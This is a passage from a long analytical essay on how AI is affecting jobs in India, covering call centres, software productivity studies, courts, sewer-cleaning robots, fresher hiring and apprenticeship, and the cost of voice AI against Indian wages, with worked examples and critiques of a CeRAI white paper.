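Neeti Sharma, the chief executive of TeamLease Digital, blames automation and digitalisation, but says demand for AI coordinators and process analysts is rising. The timing only partly supports her explanation. If these are Indian financial years, 2022–23 ended in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots based on language models can't explain much of the first drop. The end of the pandemic outsourcing boom probably contributed to both drops. Net growth of about 1% a year also doesn't show how many jobs employers cut, because new jobs elsewhere in the industry may have offset the cuts.

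Call-centre employment is shrinking worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show a year-on-year fall, and the latest fall is the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to track other office and administrative work, but after the release of ChatGPT it stalled or fell while the other work kept growing.

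This comparison is the best evidence in the study, since a general slump in office hiring would have affected both groups. It doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers changing bookings in apps instead of by phone. But large operators are openly pursuing savings from AI. Revelio Labs cites Teleperformance (now TP), which wants to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. It also cites the chief executive of the outsourcing firm TaskUs, who has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25–50%.

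The Philippines, India's main competitor, seems to contradict all this. Its contact-centre and business process segment added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 to reach 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times. Some of the difference comes from measurement, because these figures include back-office work and end in 2025. The two trends are also compatible, since a company that automates half its calls in Ohio and sends the rest to Manila reduces employment worldwide but increases it in the Philippines. In that case, Philippine growth depends on rich countries still having call centres to close.

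J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, does not think the growth proves that AI is harmless. Employers can eliminate some jobs while adding others, and hiring might have been stronger without automation. The industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. But Punongbayan points out that the original target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so the cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also slow hiring.

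People can just as easily blame AI too quickly. In Jamaica, outsourcing employment fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. The president of the industry association attributed the fall to low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). An industry leader might prefer such explanations because blaming AI could suggest to clients that they no longer need the association's members. Still, it is hard to attribute such a steep fall in one small country to AI, which is available everywhere.

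These figures make AI a likely cause of the global decline and of some of the slowdown in India, but they don't show how much of either it caused. For India, the cost-cutting cases are more worrying than the totals because, at under 7,000 rupees per agent, the low wages that brought the work to India no longer protect it from automation.

### Banks and lenders

Axis Bank, one of India's largest private banks, automated customer service before language models were in common use. By contracting fewer people, it cut its spending on outside customer-service firms by 26% over one year, even though queries grew by 10%, according to a case study by Partnership on AI (2019), an American non-profit. The cost per query therefore fell by about a third (0.74 / 1.10 = 0.67).

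The case study does not attribute all of this to the chatbot. Axis Bank introduced it along with a chat service staffed by people, a self-service FAQ page, and a better telephone menu. The bank cannot separate their effects, and probably neither can most companies that say AI has saved them money. The agents whose jobs disappeared worked for contractors, so a researcher who interviewed only the bank's own employees might have heard about an improved service and new customer insights, but not about job losses.

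In a newer case, Aiyar says bots at Bajaj Finance, a large Indian consumer lender, now call customers and close loans. Selling a loan is riskier than answering a question about one. If a bot promises a borrower an interest rate that the lender won't honour, somebody has to decide whether the lender or the software supplier is responsible. CeRAI's advice to settle liability in advance makes sense here, although CeRAI gives it for automation prompted by regulation, and a lender probably uses sales bots because they are cheap.

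### Software

Two 2026 studies of how AI affects programmers' output seem at first to disagree. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, with no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed.

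The 246 developers active in both periods also more than doubled their output, from 22.9 to 49.3, so a change in staff does not explain the increase. He and colleagues then separated the effect of starting to use AI from the effects of longer use and of the order itself. In one of their models, starting to use AI raised output by about 27%. Most of the remaining gain was associated with accumulated use, and the order had almost no effect beyond getting people to use AI. They do not treat the figure for accumulated use as a causal effect, because developers who take to AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

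Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affect both the code developers write and the software they release. They combined data on AI tool use with records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared AI users with similar developers before and after adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, meaning finished versions that people can use, by only 30%.

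The studies are compatible because they measure different stages. A pull request comes after a commit but well before a release, and between them people have to review the code, test it and decide whether it is worth having. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how strong this limit is. If AI's contribution is A, human effort is H, and both have equal weight, then

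output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises by 180% while H stays the same, output increases by only 24%. Even with unlimited A, it would increase by no more than 26%, because people could not keep up. This calculation assumes equal weights for simplicity, but the result is close to the 30% that the researchers observed.

The number of programmers a company appears to need depends heavily on whether its manager measures commits or releases. The company could produce as many commits as before with 64% fewer programmers, but it could maintain its releases with only 23% fewer. A manager who dismissed 64% would soon have too few people to review the code, a form of over-automation that hurts the firm itself. It is also unclear whether customers want more software. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

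Quartz (2026) lists several limitations of the GitHub study. The study leaves out companies' internal software, measures quality only indirectly, and covers a period when fully autonomous agents were new, so some of the extra code may not have reached users yet. The study by He and colleagues covers a private company of the kind missing from GitHub, but only one, and it stops before the release. A study that followed private code through to paying customers would be better than either.

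Neither study focuses on India. Many Indian IT firms write software for foreign clients, who can see when a project takes fewer hours and will ask to pay less, so some of the gain may go to the client. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the developers who benefit from these tools tend to be senior and to work in the Global North.

### Courts, sewers and factories

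In law, the courts are a clearer case than law firms because they publish their rules. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued a policy that forbids district court judges from using AI to reach findings or decisions. The policy allows approved tools for tasks such as translation if a qualified person checks the result. Later that year the High Court told the district courts to use speech-recognition software to record witnesses' testimony, which judges or typists had previously written by hand or typed. Someone still has to check the transcript. As regulator, the High Court has both required and limited automation, and it has settled some of the liability in advance by naming who checks the work.

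Sewer cleaning is the best example of automation for safety. Since 2013, Indian law has prohibited employers from sending people into sewers or septic tanks without protective equipment. Employers still do it, and the government told Parliament that 377 people died cleaning sewers and septic tanks from 2019 to 2023, many of them from toxic gas. Genrobotics, a Kerala company, makes a robot called Bandicoot that goes down the manhole instead. An operator on the street controls it using cameras, so it is more a remote-controlled machine than an example of AI making decisions.

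CeRAI wants such machines funded whether or not they save money, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a robot costs 3 million rupees and lasts six years, or 500,000 rupees a year. It replaces three cleaners who each earn 150,000 rupees a year and needs one operator who earns 200,000. The city saves 250,000 rupees a year in wages but spends 500,000 on the robot, so it loses 250,000. A city that cared only about its budget would keep sending people down, and would have more reason to do so if it paid them less.

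Genrobotics has trained some former sewer cleaners to operate the robots. This is a real improvement for them, and probably what the white paper means by a new role built around operating a machine. But if a robot does the work of three cleaners and needs only one operator, they cannot all move into the new role. According to Deshmukh, the researchers note that existing surveys do not track whether such roles are stable jobs or paid by the piece. Finding out what happened to the workers would require following the whole crew, including men on daily wages who were never on the city's payroll.

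The robots don't reach everyone at risk either. A city can use them in its own manholes, but a householder with a blocked septic tank may still pay two men in cash to climb in. Enforcing the law would help these men more than a robot would. The national government's NAMASTE scheme, which began in 2023, comes closer to meeting their needs by offering sewer workers health insurance and subsidies to buy their own cleaning machines.

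AI-based factory automation in India has so far produced more plans than results. Aiyar reports that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT firm, has set up a laboratory in Pune for "dark factories", which run without workers and so need no lights. His example of a working dark factory belongs to the Chinese company Xiaomi. Hyundai, which makes cars near Chennai, plans to use more than 25,000 humanoid robots across its plants worldwide by 2030. These examples don't show how automation has affected Indian factory workers.

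A photograph published with the same column shows workers in a factory in Karur, a textile town in Tamil Nadu, with cameras mounted on their heads. The cameras are probably there to record how the workers use their hands, since robot developers buy such recordings to train their machines. If so, AI has added a task to these workers' jobs and removed none, and a case study today would have to classify the change as augmentation or a new role. But the recordings would be meant to let a robot do the work later. A study of these workers, like a study of validators, could therefore describe their current jobs accurately and still mislead readers about the next ten years.

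### When automation fails

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of an employer that automated too much. It gave chatbots customer-service work that had taken about 700 people. Klarna saved money, but customers became less satisfied, and it later hired back a handful of people for problems such as identity theft, according to Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*. According to press accounts of CeRAI's paper, the researchers also found employers that rolled back automation, but the accounts don't name an Indian company that did so.

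Klarna reversed only a small part of its decision to replace people with AI, since a handful of hires is very few compared with 700. Most of its customer service remained automated, and the new hires deal with the hard cases. Headlines about companies that "regret" replacing people with AI can give the mistaken impression that the old jobs came back. The new hires' work looks like that of CeRAI's escalation specialist. That role can therefore come from successful automation or from fixing automation that went wrong, and its existence doesn't show which happened.

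Rollbacks also happen only where somebody notices the damage and has a reason to care. A shopper who dislikes a chatbot can buy elsewhere, but someone correcting a pension record has no other office to go to, so a public office with a bad chatbot may never feel the need to replace it. CeRAI's call for humility is sensible but gives such an office nothing to measure. The office could, for example, count how many people contact it again about the same problem within a week, which would reveal whether the chatbot is ending conversations without solving anything.

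A failed attempt to automate doesn't protect workers for long. The LessWrong post *Where will call center workers go* estimates that people cost $2–10 per call while AI agents will cost pennies, and attributes the reversals so far to inadequate technology and customers' preference for dealing with people. The first explanation gets weaker with every new model. Employers with that much to save will try again, including in India, where human calls cost less but still far more than pennies.

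Call centres seem to be automating even the checking. Hegde, a former call-centre worker, told the trade publication Nearshore Americas that bots now do quality assurance, which means reviewing how agents dealt with customers, and send the emails that Hegde used to write. In the same article, Rohit Agarwal, co-founder of the Indian staffing firm Zenius, guesses that 40% of call-centre operations in India are automated. Employers are training many of the remaining agents to show more empathy to angry callers, and often keep those who are good at it.

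### Whether every job was "reimagined"

CeRAI's finding that employers reimagined every job in its sample is hard to reconcile with the call centre at The Media Ant, where a bot replaced the six people who answered the telephone. Someone presumably maintains the bot, but if that counts as reimagining the six jobs, the term could describe any outcome.

Dukaan is a more interesting case because whether the abstract's claim is true there depends on what one counts as a job. Customer support survived as a kind of work, and the remaining tenth of the team probably does it very differently, so a researcher who counts kinds of work would record one reimagined job. But if each worker's position is a job, Dukaan eliminated nine out of ten support jobs. The claim is much easier to defend about kinds of work, though most readers will take it to be about people's jobs.

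Such cases were not hard to find when the researchers were writing. Reuters had published the LimeChat story a year earlier, and newspapers around the world had carried it. So the finding depends either on a sample that left out the best-known Indian examples of jobs that disappeared, or on a definition that classifies cases like these as reimagined. The full list of cases would show which.

The way researchers usually collect cases makes the first possibility quite likely. Suppose that of 100 customer-support teams in 2022, employers have closed 15 by 2026, 60 have changed their work because of AI, and 25 work as before without it. A researcher who visits existing teams that use AI will find only the 60 whose work has been reimagined, and will miss the closed and unchanged teams. The researcher would still find only reimagined teams if employers had closed 50 instead of 15.

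The number of cases matters as well. Suppose the researchers had avoided this problem and drawn *n* jobs at random from all those that AI had affected. If they found none eliminated, the true share of eliminated jobs could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. With seven jobs, one for each area in the paper, that is 35%. With 30 jobs it is just under 10%. A small sample without a single eliminated job is thus weak evidence that elimination is rare, even if the researchers chose it perfectly.

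CeRAI's reply, in effect, is that its taxonomy is only a set of hypotheses, which is a good answer for the types. A single sewer robot is enough to show that employers sometimes automate for safety. The five reasons are also useful as questions to ask about a particular case. But the claim that AI "rarely" replaces whole jobs still needs a count of how often it does.

The planned fieldwork could supply the count, but only if it is designed well. If the researchers start with companies that use AI and their current staff, they will repeat the same bias on a larger scale. They could instead start with staff lists from 2022, including contractors' lists, and find out what happened to each person and each post. This would be slow and some employers would refuse, but it would include the six people from The Media Ant's call centre.

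## Entry-level jobs and how workers gain expertise

Even a study that followed everyone on a 2022 staff list would miss the people employers never hired. Many of them are what Indian employers call freshers, new graduates or trainees looking for a first, entry-level job. CeRAI's researchers consider freshers especially at risk. They also warn that if AI does the work beginners used to learn from, companies may one day have too few people who know enough to supervise the AI.

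### The apprenticeship argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Junior jobs serve as an apprenticeship for senior ones.
2. Beginners learn judgement from the routine tasks in those jobs.
3. AI takes over the routine tasks first.
4. Companies will still need people with judgement, not least to check what AI does.

Companies will therefore run short of experienced staff unless they find another way to train them. The paper, as quoted by Webindia123, says each routine task has little value, but such tasks "collectively teach the judgement a worker later needs in a senior role". According to IANS, the researchers ask how organisations will develop their next generation of reviewers, supervisors and experts.

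Indian writers on recruitment were already making this argument before CeRAI's paper came out. People Matters' trade article *37% of entry-level tasks in India already performed by AI* also described junior jobs as an apprenticeship in repetitive tasks, and raised the question of where future managers would get their first experience. The argument depends on the claim that routine work teaches judgement, which is plausible, but the press accounts of CeRAI's paper mention no evidence for it.

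### Whether routine work teaches judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuition when their work has regular patterns and they can learn those patterns through long practice with good feedback. CeRAI's examples in Deshmukh's summary (routine code, basic contract checks and password resets) meet these conditions to very different degrees.

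Routine coding provides good conditions for learning. A beginner who makes a mistake often finds out within minutes because the program fails, and a colleague's review catches some of the other mistakes. Feedback on contracts is slower because a bad clause may cause trouble years later or never, so a beginner learns mainly from a senior lawyer's corrections. Still, someone who has read 200 ordinary contracts will find it easier to spot an unusual one.

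Resetting passwords probably teaches the least, because agents follow a script and learn little after the first few dozen calls. They may still need judgement, since the caller could be an impostor. In 2025 the American company Clorox sued the IT firm Cognizant, alleging that Cognizant's help-desk agents had given a hacker new passwords without checking who was calling. Cognizant denied responsibility and said Clorox had hired it only for a narrow help-desk service. If the allegation is true, the agents' experience of resetting passwords had not taught them when to refuse.

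Also, junior jobs serve as an apprenticeship for only some of the people who hold them. Suppose a call centre has 1,500 agents and 100 supervisors, and 15 supervisors leave each year. It needs to promote only 1% of its agents a year, so it could halve its intake and still have plenty of candidates. A shortage of supervisors would take years to appear, but graduates would have fewer jobs to apply for immediately. A law firm with two juniors for every senior could cut its junior hiring by much less before it ran short of candidates for senior jobs.

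The best evidence that technology can take away beginners' practice comes from surgery. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane studied trainee surgeons in American hospitals that used surgical robots. In open surgery, the surgeon needs the trainee's help, but a robot lets the surgeon do nearly all of the operation alone. Most trainees spent their time watching and finished their training with little skill at robotic surgery, even though the hospitals had not cut any trainee posts.

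### Whether AI speeds up or weakens learning

AI could also teach beginners faster than the old routine did. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer gradually introduced AI software that suggested replies. Agents with two months' experience who used the software performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents seem to have learned from the software rather than just copied its replies, because when it broke down, those who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

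Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found the opposite in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment for Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete a short task with a programming library that was new to them, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

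The programmers who let AI write all the code tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. They chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. The experiment was also small and tested what people remembered within about an hour, not what they could do after a year. But Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

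The two findings are compatible if learning depends on how much of the work people still do themselves. A support agent using AI has to choose a reply, adapt it and see how the customer reacts, dozens of times a day, whereas a programmer can accept the AI's code without reading it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) supports this explanation. It reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version that offered hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do significantly worse than the control group in the exam.

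Even experts may lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

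AI doesn't have to stop beginners from learning, but employers who buy it to save time will tend to choose tools that give answers, and trainees with deadlines have the same incentive.

### Why companies may train too few people

Companies had reason to train too few people long before AI. The economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) that an employer has little reason to pay for training in skills that are just as useful to a rival, because the rival can skip that cost and offer the trained worker higher pay. Trainees have therefore often paid for part of their own training by doing routine work for low wages, and AI makes that work less valuable.

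| First year of training, in rupees | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's pay | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Senior colleagues' time | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of the trainee's routine work | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Net cost to the company | 50,000 | 400,000 |

The trainee may work as hard as before, but the company can now get the same routine work from AI for 50,000 rupees. Suppose a trained worker earns the company 200,000 rupees a year more than the worker's wages. The company used to recover the cost of training in three months, but now needs two years. If a rival hires the worker after one year by offering an extra 100,000 a year, the rival still makes 100,000 a year, while the first company loses 200,000 on the training.

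Each company would then rather hire trained people than train its own, which works only if someone else does the training. Public training schemes are one way to share the cost. Another is a bond, which requires an employee who leaves early to repay the employer. In 2025 India's Supreme Court upheld a bond of 200,000 rupees that a public bank had imposed on an employee who resigned within three years. A bond of that size would exactly cover the loss in the example, but the worker would owe more than half of a trainee's annual pay.

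AI could also change what an expert is worth. SightsIn Plus' *Shrinking IT entry level jobs in India need for new talent models* describes the "Expertise Leverage Ratio" of the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, which concerns whether experts who use AI still have enough ability of their own to justify hiring apprentices. If AI makes each expert productive enough to earn the company 400,000 rupees a year instead of 200,000, the company recovers the cost of training in one year. It may never recover that cost if AI does nearly everything the expert can do.

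### Graduate hiring in Indian IT

Indian IT firms are hiring far fewer freshers than they used to, but much of the decline came too early for AI to explain it. Infosys, one of the largest firms, reported hiring about 85,000 freshers in the year to March 2022, about 50,000 the next year and about 12,000 the year after. The number recovered slightly, to about 15,000, in the year to March 2025. During the steepest part of the decline, AI coding tools were still fairly limited and large clients were only beginning to try them.

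Recruitment can fall sharply even when technology hasn't changed anyone's work, because companies hire both to grow and to replace people who leave. If a firm with 100,000 employees grows by 15% in a year when 20% of its staff leave, it has to hire 35,000 people. If growth then stops and only 12% leave, because rivals aren't hiring either, it needs 12,000, a drop of about two-thirds. Something similar happened to Indian IT firms after the pandemic boom, when higher interest rates made American clients more careful with money.

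The more recent decline is harder to explain without AI. Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), a Chinese translation of articles from the Financial Times and the Indian newspaper The Daily Pioneer, puts headcount at the top firms 5–6% below its 2023 level. Open technology positions in June were at their lowest in 28 months and 17% below a year earlier. The article attributes the decline to economic uncertainty and to American clients adopting AI themselves. An Indian supplier would see its clients' use of AI as weak demand, so the two causes are not fully separate.

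TCS's workforce fell almost 4%, from 607,979 in March 2025 to 584,519 a year later, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* (2026). The article also cites a TeamLease Digital estimate of close to 40,000 layoffs across Indian technology in about a year, many of them among mid-level managers. The layoffs of managers don't fit the idea that AI affects beginners first. They may have happened because companies that hired few freshers in 2023 and 2024 now have fewer people to manage.

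The largest Indian study of the question is *AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different*, an ICRIER report by Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 651 respondents at IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. 65% said AI had reduced their organisation's hiring, while 24% said it had increased it. At entry level, 55% reported lower employment than two years earlier and 35% reported higher. At mid-level, 42% reported a rise and 25% reported a fall. At senior level, 82% reported no change.

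These answers support CeRAI's concern about juniors, but the question about each level did not mention AI, so the 55% includes firms where demand was weak. The survey also counts respondents rather than workers. About 17% of respondents came from firms with fewer than 100 employees and 14% from firms with more than 10,000, so one answer could represent a few dozen jobs or several hundred thousand.

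Mishra and colleagues see no sign of large-scale job losses and stress that total employment has kept growing. Employment in computer programming and related work rose from 3.8 million to 5.2 million over the two years to 2023–24. But their main figures for total employment, from the official household survey, end that year, so they don't cover any effects AI agents have had since. Who employs people could also have changed without reducing the total. Foreign companies have been opening their own technology offices in India, which may hire experienced engineers who would once have worked for TCS or Infosys.

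The researchers found that demand rose most for the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers. They take this as evidence that AI is augmenting workers, although they acknowledge in a footnote that firms may simply be using AI where demand is growing fastest. Entry-level jobs can also disappear while an occupation grows. When the researchers asked which roles and skills the industry was phasing out, 95 of about 595 usable answers mentioned entry-level programming and 227 mentioned data entry and other clerical work.

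The report also describes AI as "labour-augmenting", partly because 38% of the most affected divisions produced more with smaller teams. That is good for productivity, but it looks more like displacement for the people no longer on those teams. OpenAI supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with OpenAI staff. This support probably didn't distort the numbers on entry-level work, since they are unwelcome for an AI company, but the optimistic reading of them deserves more caution.

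The claim that AI already does more than a third of entry-level work in India comes from Cognizant's *37% of Entry-Level Tasks in India Already Done by AI* (2026). Cognizant and the education company Pearson paid for the study. Wakefield Research surveyed 750 senior human-resources staff in the United States, Britain and India at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The press release compares India with a "global average" of 33%, which therefore covers only those three countries.

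The 37% figure is an estimate by managers who mostly don't do the work themselves. Nobody measured any tasks for the study. Cognizant sells AI services and Pearson sells training, so both benefit if employers believe that entry-level work is changing fast. Cognizant's own recruitment is more informative. It hired 20,000 fresh graduates in 2025 and expects to hire more than that in 2026. Even if AI does 37% of a beginner's tasks, one large employer still wants more beginners, perhaps because a junior with AI can do some of the work of a more expensive colleague.

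AI is probably one reason Indian IT hiring has been weak in recent years, but not the main reason for the collapse that began in 2022. The next recovery in demand will test this. If firms' revenue grows strongly again and they still hire few freshers, weak demand will no longer be a convincing explanation.

### Young workers in other countries

The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that American advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 35% in 18 months, and attributes much of this to AI, citing Revelio Labs. The fall alone is weak evidence of AI's effect because companies advertise fewer jobs in any slowdown. A better test is whether young people in occupations exposed to AI did worse than both older workers in the same occupations and young people in other work.

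*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen since late 2022 relative to that of people the same age in less exposed ones. It estimated the relative decline at 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and at 16% in a revision that November. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

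Interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. They rose sharply in 2022, and advertisements for software developers were already falling before ChatGPT came out that November. The researchers compared workers within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of higher rates if they lead a company to hire less across the board. It doesn't fully remove the effect if higher rates make a company cancel long-term projects and cut junior programmers' jobs in particular. But the researchers found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies and computing occupations, so interest rates alone probably don't explain it.

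In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger compared American companies that adopted AI with companies that did not. Junior employment fell at the adopting companies, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than because they dismissed more.

Other researchers have found little effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but the researchers could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2%. In the United States, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and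 the internet spread.

The studies contradict each other less than their headlines do, because a large effect on a small group barely changes an average. If 8% of workers are aged 22 to 25, a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, and employment in that group falls by 16%, the economy loses about 0.26% of its jobs. The Yale researchers could hardly have seen a loss that small in the mix of occupations. The Danish averages likewise cover mostly people with established careers, though Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones.

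The American evidence that AI has reduced junior employment is therefore fairly good but not conclusive, and it applies only to young people in certain occupations. All these studies use data from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents could do much less than they can now.

### Junior jobs built around checking AI

According to Deshmukh, CeRAI's remedy is to redesign junior jobs so that beginners supervise AI and correct its mistakes instead of doing the routine work themselves. Employers already seem to expect this. In Cognizant's survey, 96% of respondents thought entry-level staff would supervise or manage AI systems within five years. That prediction doesn't cover how many entry-level jobs will remain.

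The remedy is also partly circular, because checking work takes much of the judgement that people used to learn by doing it. The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were weakest at finding errors, which is what a supervisor of AI has to do. A trainee who has never reviewed a contract alone may approve a bad AI review because it is well written.

A better design would keep some practice without AI. A law firm could ask trainees to review every fifth contract themselves before they see the AI's version, and then go through the differences with a senior lawyer. It could also plant mistakes in the AI's reviews and tell trainees afterwards which ones they missed, giving them the quick feedback that contract work normally lacks. Airports train baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

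Such practice is expensive. If checking an AI review takes a tenth as long as reviewing a contract by hand, a trainee who only checks needs 10% of the hours that manual review took. A trainee who does every fifth contract by hand and checks the rest needs 28%, nearly three times as many. The firm still saves most of the hours, but a competitor that skips the practice saves more. Indian IT firms already hesitate over much simpler training. In the survey by Mishra and colleagues, 68% of firms named high cost and uncertain returns as an obstacle to adapting their workforce, and only 4% had given AI training to more than half their staff in the previous year.

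CeRAI's researchers say they don't know whether companies will redesign junior careers or just hire fewer juniors. Hiring fewer seems more likely wherever trained staff can easily leave for a rival, as they can in Indian IT. The World Economic Forum warns that companies which cut junior staff will have weaker succession plans and adopt AI more slowly. But those problems come later, and a manager under pressure to cut this year's spending may have left by then.

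Training too few freshers is harder to correct than training too many. A company with too many trainees can hire fewer the next year. One with too few experienced people has to find them elsewhere, and if its rivals stopped training at the same time, it will have to wait years for new ones. The industry experts who spoke to CNA fear a shortage of experienced workers in India unless companies and universities do more to develop young people. Companies that stop training may still turn out to be right, because a fresher hired today would be a senior employee in the mid-2030s, and by then AI may need much less supervision.

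## Which workers and firms bear the costs

CeRAI's researchers expect other groups besides freshers to lose out. Their white paper, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), also contrasts formal with informal workers, cities with villages, large firms with MSMEs, and English with India's regional languages. The researchers warn that their cases are illustrations and not a representative sample, so these contrasts are mostly predictions.

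The full text also lists seven sub-types missing from the press accounts, two of which depend on the price of AI. In one, cheap, "good-enough" AI takes over routine work such as simple calls and bookkeeping. In the other, work such as advanced legal research needs the most capable models, which many Indian employers can't afford to use on a large scale. The researchers consider this cost of access distinctive to India, and it affects most of the other contrasts.

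### What AI costs beside an Indian wage

Ravindran and colleagues collected 2026 prices for a minute of customer service by telephone.

| What the employer pays for | Rupees per minute |
|---|---|
| A human agent, including office, management and idle time | 8–20 |
| Voice AI that a supplier runs for the employer | 4–9 |
| Basic voice AI, without integration or support | 0.4–2 |

The IIT Madras white paper concludes that a human agent costs four to five times as much as managed voice AI, but its own figures don't support this. At the midpoints, a human agent costs 14 rupees and managed AI 6.5, or about twice as much, and the ranges overlap. Only the most expensive agents cost five times as much as the cheapest managed AI. The prices come from industry guides, some published by companies that sell voice AI, so the real gap may be smaller still.

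Even AI at half the price of a person can lose money. Suppose every call starts with the AI, which resolves a share s of the calls and passes the rest to a person who starts again. If a minute costs p with the AI and h with a person, the employer saves

s × h − p

on each minute of calls. The saving is positive only if h is greater than p / s. With AI that costs 6.5 rupees a minute and resolves 60% of calls, a person has to cost more than about 11 rupees a minute.

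The employer must also recover the fixed cost of testing the AI and connecting it to customer records. Suppose this cost is 2 million rupees and each agent talks for 60,000 minutes a year.

| Cost of a human minute, in rupees | Saving per minute of calls | Smallest call centre that recovers the fixed cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.7 | None |
| 10 | −0.5 | None |
| 14 | 1.9 | 18 agents |
| 20 | 5.5 | 7 agents |
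| 50 (roughly an American agent) | 23.5 | 2 agents |

The same software can therefore be worth buying in Ohio but a waste of money in a small town in Tamil Nadu. Even so, low wages give workers little protection. If the AI's price fell to 4 rupees, the bottom of the current range, a call centre with 42 agents at 8 rupees a minute would break even. Typed conversations are also much cheaper to automate than spoken ones, so LimeChat can charge less than 7,000 rupees a month for each agent it replaces.

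AI prices could also rise. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030, as data centres become more expensive and suppliers stop subsidising their customers. At the paper's exchange rate, $3 would buy 18 minutes of work from a human agent who costs 14 rupees a minute. The forecast may well be wrong, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Still, an employer that has dismissed all its human agents would have little bargaining power if a supplier raised its prices.

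The price of the model matters less in a call centre than the debate about "affordable AI" suggests. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, charges $0.80 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini costs about $4.50. At those prices, a customer-service conversation of 5,000 tokens would cost 0.3 rupees with Sarvam's model and 1.9 rupees with OpenAI's. Five minutes of managed voice AI costs more than 30 rupees in total.

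A legal task on long documents that uses 5 million tokens would cost about 340 rupees with Sarvam's model and 1,900 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. A junior lawyer paid 30,000 rupees a month earns about 1,200 per working day. Sarvam's lower price could therefore determine whether a small law firm uses AI at all, if its model does the work well enough. Frontier models cost more than GPT-5.4 Mini, which is a small model.

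The government subsidised roughly 40% of the 2.5 billion rupees' worth of computing that Sarvam used to train its model. The public is therefore helping to pay for AI that some employers will use to replace workers, which strengthens the case for public funding of those workers' transition.

### Large firms and small ones

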